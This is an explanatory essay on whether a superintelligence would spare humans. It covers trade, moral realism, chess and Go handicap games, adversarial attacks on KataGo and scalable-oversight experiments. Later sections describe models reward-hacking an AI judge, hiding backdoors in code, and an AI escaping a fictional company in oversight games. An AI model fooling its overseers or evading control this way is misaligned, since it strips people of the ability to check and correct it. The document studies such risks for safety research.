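People might not need kindness if a superintelligence could profit from dealing with them. Economists have a strong argument for this hope, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries:

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
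|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, 26 in all. Sylvania works 30 hours on hot dogs and 20 on buns, 50 in all.

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is greater in buns. In the six hours it needs for 10 hot dogs, it could make 22.5 buns, so it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes. Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both countries. At two buns per hot dog, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, then trade 30 buns for 15 of the 45 hot dogs that Sylvania makes in 45 hours. Each country ends up with 30 of each, and Freedonia works one hour less than it would without trade, while Sylvania works five hours less.

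This gain from *comparative advantage* would remain even if Freedonia were a thousand times faster at both, as long as it was still relatively better at one. However, the argument assumes that Sylvania's workers will survive whatever they earn, and it leaves out the possibility that Freedonia could do better by taking Sylvania's land.

Horses lacked both kinds of protection. Suppose a horse costs $3 a day to feed and stable, and its ploughing is worth $5 a day to a farmer. Once a tractor can do the same work for $1, the farmer will pay at most $1 for the horse's work, which doesn't cover its upkeep. The horse may still have a comparative advantage in some job, but this doesn't help if the job pays less than the upkeep. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horse numbers later recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding.

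People also need land and sunlight that a machine could use. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Crops turn at most about 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding one person takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert 20% of that light would supply 2,000 watts of electricity. Once a computer running on that power could do more valuable work than the person, a purely selfish owner of the field would replace the crops with panels. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could turn people's atoms into a better trading partner.

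Unlike horses, people can own property, so a retired person whose labour nobody wants can live on rent from a house. If superintelligent machines respected human property, people could lease them land and live well without working. But this argument differs from Ricardo's because it relies on the stronger party to obey a rule even when it would gain by breaking it. As Yudkowsky notes, European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but often took their land instead.

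Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, has defended the prospects for trade between people and AI systems against the objection that humans don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning places too narrow for people to reach, and that the main reason humans don't hire them is that the two can't communicate. People can talk to AI systems. This is a good reason to expect trade while people can still do something cheaply that machines can't, but not once a machine can build small robots to do the same jobs.

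### Would a wiser machine be kinder?

Some people hope that a mind much wiser than ours would also be morally better. Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can argue for this. A superintelligence would discover many truths that people have missed, and some of these might be moral. It would then understand that suffering is bad no matter who suffers, and act accordingly.

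In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who begins by justifying his conduct to his neighbours finds no principled place to stop before he has included everyone who can suffer. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Even if this man is excellent at getting what he wants, most people think he is making a mistake. If they are right, we can use reason to criticise goals as well as the means to them.

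The orthogonality thesis can survive even if Singer and Parfit are right about morality. Parfit's man, who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays, might agree that his preference is irrational and still keep it. A con man understands very well how his victims will feel, and he cheats them anyway. The realist's argument works only if recognising a moral truth also moves any sufficiently intelligent mind to act on it, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether it does.

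Impartial kindness might also be bad for humans. A perfectly impartial machine could conclude that the Sun's energy would support far more happiness in a trillion digital minds than in eight billion people. If it were right, acting on that conclusion would benefit the universe but kill the people who had relied on the machine's wisdom.

The human record gives limited support to the hope that the stronger will treat the weaker well. Over the past sixty years, moral concern for animals has grown, many countries have passed stronger animal welfare laws, and scientists have learned much more about what animals feel. But according to Our World in Data, the number of land animals slaughtered for meat rose throughout the same period, as a larger and richer population demanded more of it.

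### Someone may be watching

Even a selfish superintelligence might be kind out of caution. Bostrom argued in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that beings more powerful than humans may exist, such as older superintelligences elsewhere, beings that run our world as a simulation, or a god. He calls whoever has the most influence at the largest scale the "cosmic host" and suggests that it may have norms that newcomers should respect. His advice is mainly for people deciding what kind of AI to build, but an AI could reason the same way and might suspect that the host cares how newcomers treat the weak.

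In the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca advised a friend to treat his slaves as he would want his own superiors to treat him. A superintelligence that might one day meet something stronger could have a selfish reason to follow this advice.

An AI can expect to gain by sparing people even if it thinks an observer is unlikely. Suppose sparing them takes a billionth of its resources, and an observer who approved would reward it with an extra 1%. The AI then expects to gain if it puts the chance of such an observer above one in ten million (10⁻⁹ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁷).

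But an observer might equally reward an AI for wasting nothing, or punish it for leaving people alive. If the AI couldn't tell which was more likely, the possibilities would cancel out. Christiano offers a reason to think they wouldn't. Any people elsewhere in reality who controlled their AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their makers, and reward the merciful ones. Any species that builds a superintelligence has a reason to want mercy, whereas few would care whether AIs were wasteful.

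The argument that an AI might show mercy in case it is being observed requires someone to solve the problem that the argument is supposed to make less urgent. Soares finds such reasoning unconvincing, and a commenter on his post compared it to a last desperate attempt by people who have given up on solving the problem directly. It also works only while the AI remains in doubt, since a machine that became certain it was unobserved would have no further reason to be merciful. Caution of this sort has also done little for animals. Few people have stopped eating chicken as a precaution, although many believe that a god will judge them and many now expect machines more intelligent than they are.

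### The octopus and the bear

*Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith, 2024) contrasts two documentary films. In one, *My Octopus Teacher*, the film-maker Craig Foster dives every day into a kelp forest off South Africa and visits a wild octopus. She is wary at first, but one day he moves his hand slightly towards her, and she reaches out and touches it. Before long she rides on his hand and lets him stroke her.

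*Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among bears in an Alaskan national park. He petted them, talked to them and said he would die for them. He refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

Both men approached another species gently, but Foster was stronger than the octopus, so his gentleness largely decided how she fared. Treadwell was weaker than the bears. Werner Herzog, who directed *Grizzly Man*, saw indifference and a "half-bored interest in food" in their faces, without kinship or mercy. For years that indifference was enough to keep Treadwell alive. A weaker party can live beside an indifferent stronger one for a long time, until the stronger one wants the weaker one itself or something it has.

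One of the men who cleaned up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects the reverse problem with AI, which may seem more human than it is because developers train it to seem human and it may have reasons to exaggerate the likeness. A bear's blank stare at least gave Treadwell some warning. A superintelligence could understand people better than their friends do and have perfect manners even if it didn't care about them.

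Carlsmith still thinks Treadwell was right to treat bears as fellow creatures, and that some AIs will deserve the same. Killing someone doesn't show that a bear can't suffer, and an AI could also be both dangerous and a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. He wants people to approach AIs with curiosity and respect as well as fear. Christiano attributes a related argument to people who are more willing to hand the future over to AI, such as the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The argument is that humans in the AIs' position would not want to serve their makers forever, so humans should not try to build a society in which AI systems do.

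If people should treat AI systems gently, it is because the systems might be able to suffer, and that reason holds even if the systems never treat people gently in return. Treadwell's death shows the danger of being gentle in the hope of a return. Kind treatment might influence an AI that learns from how people behave, but nobody has shown that it would make a superintelligence kind.

For now people are the stronger party, and their treatment of animals suggests mistakes they might make with AI. AI systems are useful, profitable and easy to copy, and people own them, so if any could suffer, their position would be more like that of a farmed chicken than a pet dog. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system suffers, and one trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. People can take some precautions cheaply and without giving up control. In 2025,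 for example, Anthropic promised to keep the trained networks of its publicly released models after retiring them, partly in case the models' interests matter.

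## Handicap games against superhuman chess and Go programs

A chess program has no concern for its opponent, so a person playing against one can rely only on skill and any head start. Strong players have long given weaker ones *odds*, usually by starting without one of their own pieces. Ratings measure the gap in skill between two players, so odds games show how large a head start makes up for a given gap.

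Without a handicap, people have no real chance against top chess programs. Nobody knows how these programs would rate on the human scale, because their ratings come mostly from games against one another. If a top program were rated 3,500 on that scale, then by the Elo formula a human rated 2,400, about the level of an International Master, would score one point in roughly 560 games. With an extra rook and plenty of time to think, a player of that strength now scores about one point in every two games.

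### How Leela plays for mistakes

The best program at giving odds is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. For any position, Leela's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then looks further ahead, mostly along the moves that have worked out best so far. It selects the opponent's replies in the same way, so the longer it runs, the stronger the replies it predicts.

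This works badly when Leela starts a queen down. Every move loses against good enough replies, so a long search rates a clever trap as no better than a quiet retreat. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured the effect against a fixed opponent. Leela won 35% of its queen-odds games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000.

Joshi's remedy stops the imagined opponent from improving as the search continues. The search explores the opponent's replies normally up to a set number of visits, then freezes the proportion given to each. If by then it has tried a natural recapture seven times and the correct quiet reply three times, it keeps giving the quiet reply a 30% probability however long it runs. A trap that wins against the recapture and loses against the quiet reply therefore keeps a value of 0.7, whereas the ordinary search would gradually lower it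 towards 0. With this change, Leela won 58% of the games at 800 positions per move and 82% at 20,000. Against people online, it gained about 150 rating points.

Two earlier changes had helped, according to the forum post *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Leela's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as the weaker player. They then trained separate networks for particular handicaps. Leela played the training games against an engine that imitated strong human play, as Marcogio9 explained in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024).

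*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this approach to rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but she gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If she instead always plays paper, she wins half the games and loses a quarter, until her opponent notices and switches to scissors. Leela's odds versions likewise play moves that a perfect opponent would punish, because people usually don't.

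### A rook ahead in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games running at once on a home computer. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the Leela project's own account, reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of 31 games it started without a rook.

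That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%, which corresponds to a 155-point advantage by the Elo formula. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela's performance rating was 2321. This figure is rough because there were so few games; if they were independent, the 95% range would be about 2220 to 2460. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings often lag behind their strength, so Leela's true performance may have been higher.

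Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, a score that the website Lichess calculates by comparing a player's moves with an engine's analysis. Some players lost with 90–92%. This is partly because of how the score works, since anyone who keeps a winning position throughout will score highly. But it also fits how the games went. The five winners simplified into endgames they could win, while most of the losers eventually overlooked something in a complicated position.

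Leela does even better in shorter games. In blitz, mostly with three minutes plus two seconds a move, it has won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, again starting without a rook. Its performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Extra thinking time therefore helped the humans far more than being given a rook instead of a knight would, a difference the Leela Chess Zero project estimates at about 200 points in classical chess.

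| Leela's handicap | Speed | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | About 2600 |
| Rook | Classical | About 2400 |
| Two knights | Classical | About 2000 |
| Rook | Blitz | About 2900 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | About 2600 |
| Queen | Blitz | Nearly 2400 |

Some of these estimates rest on little evidence. The estimate for two-knight odds is a guess about experienced adults, since Leela's performance rating was only 1743 over five games, three of them against underrated juniors. The estimate for knight odds has better support. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match (Naphth, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025), won a classical match against Leela at knight odds. The match was close, and Leela scored evenly in the games it started without its king's knight, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela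 Knight Odds Classical match*.

The table also shows that a piece isn't worth a fixed number of rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* had suggested about 70 points per unit of material, counting a knight as 3 units and a rook as 4.6. At that rate, knight and rook odds would be about 110 points apart, roughly half the later estimate.

### Grandmasters against the odds

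In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat Leela 7–3 at knight odds after long preparation, as Sadler reported in *GM David Navara* (2024). Later that year, with a new network, Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same odds. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, drew a match with Leela at queen odds in which each side had very little time, then lost 14–2 in blitz at knight odds. He also lost a match at rook odds 9½–4½, and Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he had expected the rook to make more of a difference. These matches were played at different speeds, so they don't measure how fast Leela improved, but strong players overestimated how much an extra piece would help them.

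Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, offered $300 in March 2026 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela gave up its queen for one knight. After 300 games it had scored over 86% against the strongest entrants, and Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records that the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman then opened a second challenge, with Leela starting without either knight.

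The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing because people blunder too easily at that speed. In the same discussion, *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) accepted that the program's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that few titled players would play those for a small prize and that cheating would be harder to detect. The Jerusalem results support his estimate of the drop. They also weaken Whittington's objection, because players with 90 minutes and an extra rook still lost more than half their games.

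### A superhuman program that loses to bad play

Leela's odds versions exploit the mistakes that people tend to make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used much the same approach against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

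Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which found what they call the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. It then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring, and captures them all. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

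The attack won 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well beyond the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle, because under the Elo formula a player who is better than one opponent must also be better than everyone that opponent can beat.

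People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

That is the best case yet of people defeating a program far stronger than themselves, but they needed another program to show them how. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw in the three years before the adversary found it. People who only watched KataGo play would probably have missed it. The adversary found it by playing an enormous number of games against a copy that could not learn from its losses. Overseers might look for flaws in an AI system the same way if they can copy and test it before release.

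### Three repairs that failed

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but became effective again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

The researchers first tested KataGo's own repair. A new cyclic attack beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attack made an earlier network give away two stones for no reason. The researchers then tried nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, although it used only about a quarter as much computing power as the defender. Finally,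 they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and an adjusted attack won 78% of the time.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 27% when it examined 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computing power, but a new attacker could adapt. Their results go up to the May 2024 network, so it is unclear whether KataGo still has the flaw in late 2026.

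A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wrote that KataGo might either have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or have such a vast number of errors that somebody could always find another. The later experiments fall between these possibilities. Most of the successful attacks use the same kind of ring, which people can easily teach a novice to defend against, but thousands of training games did not teach KataGo the general idea.

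### Partners, liars and teachers

In 1998 Kasparov tried "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer during the game. For some years people could improve on a program by choosing between its suggestions, and in 2005 two amateurs with several computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers of their own. Programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one will usually make the move worse, as expected from the calculation about flagged moves. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly all games now end in draws. These draws suggest that a human partner has little room to help, but they don't prove that partners add nothing, because good play on both sides should lead to a draw anyway.

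Human judgement still improves Leela's odds play through decisions made before the game starts. Kaufman chooses its openings, networks and settings, and Joshi's change to the search was made because a person noticed that a stronger search was making Leela weaker. In both cases people knew something about human opponents that the standard program did not take into account.

A partner also has to be honest. In 2023 members of the internet forum LessWrong organised a few games of "deception chess", in which a weaker player took advice from three stronger ones. One adviser wanted to help and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know which was which. Taking a vote doesn't work, since the two liars can agree on the same bad move. The player has to compare the advisers' arguments, which is possible when a move loses a piece in two turns but much harder when the damage appears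 fifteen moves later. There were far too few games, all informal, to estimate how often the honest adviser wins.

Some people have tried to narrow the gap by learning from the programs. Researchers led by Lisa Schut searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that were rare in human games and that a second network could learn from examples. They turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved. The sample was small and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the study shows that people can learn at least some ideas that only a machine had found. The grandmasters were already near the top of the human range, however, and a wider gap between human and machine might leave fewer ideas that anyone could learn.

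### From the board to the world

The table offers some support to people who expect structural advantages to hold. In classical chess, playing without its two knights lowers Leela's rating to about 2000. The Elo formula then gives a grandmaster rated 2800 an expected score of 99%, even though the grandmaster can't predict Leela's exact moves (Vingean uncertainty). A draw may also be enough for an overseer who only has to stay in control. In Jerusalem the humans won or drew 13 of 31 games, and Leela often let opponents force a draw while Leela was still far behind.

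The opposing argument starts from how badly people misjudged those advantages. A perfect player would always win with an extra rook, but humans are far from perfect. An even match is a poor standard for safety, and to expect a 99% score at rook odds in classical chess, a human would need a rating of about 3200. Nobody has ever reached 2900. Early results were also misleading because the programs played as if their opponents were perfect. A handicap that looks safe against today's AI system could fail once someone adapts the same system to exploit human weaknesses.

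Both readings fit the chess results because they concern advantages of different sizes. I think the games are good evidence both that a large enough advantage can beat far greater skill and that people misjudge how large it must be until they have played many games. Xiong improved after a losing first day, and Navara could practise beforehand. In a real conflict with a superintelligence, people might have no chance to practise.

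Much else about chess favours the human. The rules don't change, both players see the whole board, and everyone knows the program is trying to checkmate the king. Leela can't hide a move, bribe the arbiter or restore its missing rook. A superintelligence might conceal what it was doing or persuade people to give it more resources, and its overseers might not know its goals.

Other differences between chess and oversight help people. Unlike a chess player, who must play alone and within the rules, overseers can work in teams, use other AI systems, slow the work down or refuse to continue. They can also choose the system's handicap, for example by keeping it off the internet. But unlike a missing rook, that handicap lasts only while people enforce it, and relaxing it makes the system more useful to them.

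## Experiments in which a weaker judge oversees a stronger AI

Someone who asks an AI system whether a contract is valid may never learn whether the answer was right, whereas the winner of a game against Leela is known when the game ends. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger AI system. To test these methods, researchers choose questions whose answers they know, put them to a judge weaker than the system, and count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

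Researchers can make the judge weaker by hiding a text that the system can read, by using a smaller AI model as the judge, or by recruiting people who don't know the subject. One common baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In many experiments the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it would give anyway, a judge who always agrees scores as well as the system does, which makes the baseline much harder to beat.

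### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model could teach a strong one. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples of a task, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They then compared it with a copy of GPT-4 trained on the correct answers. EleutherAI, a research group that tried to improve on the method, describes the measure they used:

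performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has closed half the gap between the teacher and the copy. GPT-4, as the student, typically closed about half of it on language tasks. When the researchers also trained GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), adds that GPT-4 could solve hard problems on which its small teacher model had failed.

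GPT-4 could surpass its teacher because it already had most of the ability, and the labels mainly showed it which task to do. But recovery was poor when the researchers trained a model to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their systems. Burns and colleagues warned that methods based on human feedback might work badly for superhuman models. EleutherAI tried several other training methods, and only the one based on confidence may have helped consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows in theory that the student's errors depend heavily on how good the teacher is, and that too much training on weak labels makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

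A superintelligence might copy its teachers' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 did, because it could predict them better. It would then learn to tell people what they already believed. GPT-4 also had no reason to hide what it knew, whereas a system with its own goals might have one.

### Debates over a hidden text

In theory, two AIs arguing for opposite answers can help a judge reach conclusions she could never have worked out alone. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters argued about a long story that only they could read. Human judges who followed a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

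Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They became less accurate when a single consultant was stronger, because they agreed with it more often, including when it was wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a likely reason from an earlier experiment with human consultants, where many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point to that evidence.

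Much of this success probably came from hiding the story from the judge, since the debaters could quote passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. People overseeing a superintelligence might be able to read its whole plan and still not understand it, just as someone in the eleventh century could have looked at a sketch of an air conditioner without understanding how it worked.

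Elasky and colleagues therefore hid nothing from the judge. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy in five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

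The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. It helped mainly by getting judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. For example, a critic could name an input that made a program fail, which is far easier to check than the whole program. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings. Some pairings had large gaps in ability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while the model judging it could solve only 12.5%.

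### When a system trains against its judge

A judge can do well on a fixed set of arguments and still fail when a system is trained on her verdicts, because the system learns to produce whatever she approves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems and an AI judge that never changed. The model in training began slightly weaker than the judge but soon became stronger.

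Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising even after the share of correct answers began to fall, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that looked right. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The best result was 74.7% correct with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the best result without a critic.

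Debate did not work at first. The critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting the critic to 150 words. They think that without limits of some kind, debate training will probably teach systems to fool the judge. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a complicated mistake.

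The researchers could see the problem because they could check the judge's verdicts against the correct answers. A company training a system on questions nobody can answer would see only the rising scores.

### People as judges

Most of these judges were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 human judges, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as debater and consultant. The questions were about little-known facts of science and technology. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate about them and chose again.

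People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not change meaningfully after a conversation with a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Guessing between two statements gives 50%, so a debate that only made people unsure enough to guess would have raised the first group's accuracy by almost nine points. The consultancy group started near 50%, so we can't use it to tell how much of the debate group's gain came from guessing. Debate did better when the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

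AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges were no better than panels of three. When the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a judge with the correct minority view gave it up more often than a judge with a wrong minority view switched to the correct one. This is the weakness of relying on several checks that share one kind of understanding. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse pattern.

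*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic baseline than a consultant who is wrong half the time. The researchers told people that the system was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from an older OpenAI model. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. People scored about 56% before talking to it and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

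In the second study, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes of online research per question to check an answer from GPT-4. They became more confident in its answers even when the answers were wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, someone who looks up five claims in an answer and finds them true will trust its conclusion more, even if the conclusion depends on a sixth, unchecked claim that is false. A checklist written by GPT-4 did not help. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else.

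An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse after longer conversations with the model. The participants may have gained mostly by answering the questions they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

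Overall accuracy can also make poor oversight look good. If a system is right 99% of the time, a judge who agrees with everything scores 99% and catches none of its mistakes. A better test is how often the judge is right when the system is wrong. In the first of these studies, people did better on the questions the system got wrong if they had first read arguments for both answers, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

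### How success changes with the gap

All these experiments compare a few judges with a few systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find a general relationship between the capability gap and the chance that oversight succeeds. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. They tested up to 14 language models in four games:

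- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge who hasn't seen the source text chooses between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates what happens.

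The models played one another as both overseer and overseen. Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating for each role in every game, because a model can be good at spotting lies but bad at telling them. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They expected a model's game rating to plateau at both low and high levels of general ability. Below some level, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements in ability don't raise its rating. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, after which more intelligence doesn't help.

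They checked the curve with a counting game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Weak models wrote programs that played badly, stronger models wrote better ones, and the best models found this strategy and could not improve further.

The effect of general ability differed across the four oversight games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better at getting past one. In Mafia, both roles improved, but the overseeing villagers improved faster. Backdoor Code was more worrying, because general ability helped the model planting the flaw more than it helped the inspector. More capable models more often produced a flawed program that worked, though they did not hide flaws better.

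### Oversight in steps

People could oversee a much stronger AI in steps, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trusting that model to oversee the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

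Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and every point of general ability is worth one point in the game. Let h be the overseer's head start, meaning how far it would outrate an equally capable opponent because the game favours its role. With n equal steps, the chance that they all succeed is:

[1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − h)/400))]^n

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
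|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

Extra steps help only if the overseer already has a head start, and even then too many make oversight worse. Without a head start, one step is best. Leela's missing rook gives its opponent this kind of head start, and an overseer might get one from being able to inspect a system's code or run it many times.

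The calculation assumes that once a system has been successfully overseen, it can be trusted to oversee the next. But catching a dishonest system does not make it honest, and a dishonest system that passed would be in charge of checking its successor. Engels and colleagues also multiply the chances as if the steps were independent, though they acknowledge that in practice errors at one step could affect the next.

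### Four success rates and the Elo formula

For a system 400 points above the first overseer, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The ordinary Elo formula gives a player who is 400 points weaker an expected score of about 9%. The figures don't support comparing oversight with a weaker chess player, so they don't show that oversight does far better in Debate and little better in the other three games.

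It is a coincidence that 9.4% is close to 9%. The 9% applies to a single contest between two players whose ratings differ by 400 points in that contest. Engels and colleagues measure the 400 points in general ability. Their fitted lines convert this into a gap in each game, which may be much larger or smaller than 400 points and depends on which role the rules favour. Their success rates also assume the best number of steps, so some are the chance of winning several contests in a row.

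The 51.7% estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acted at random would almost never win, so 13.5% in Mafia may represent more skill.

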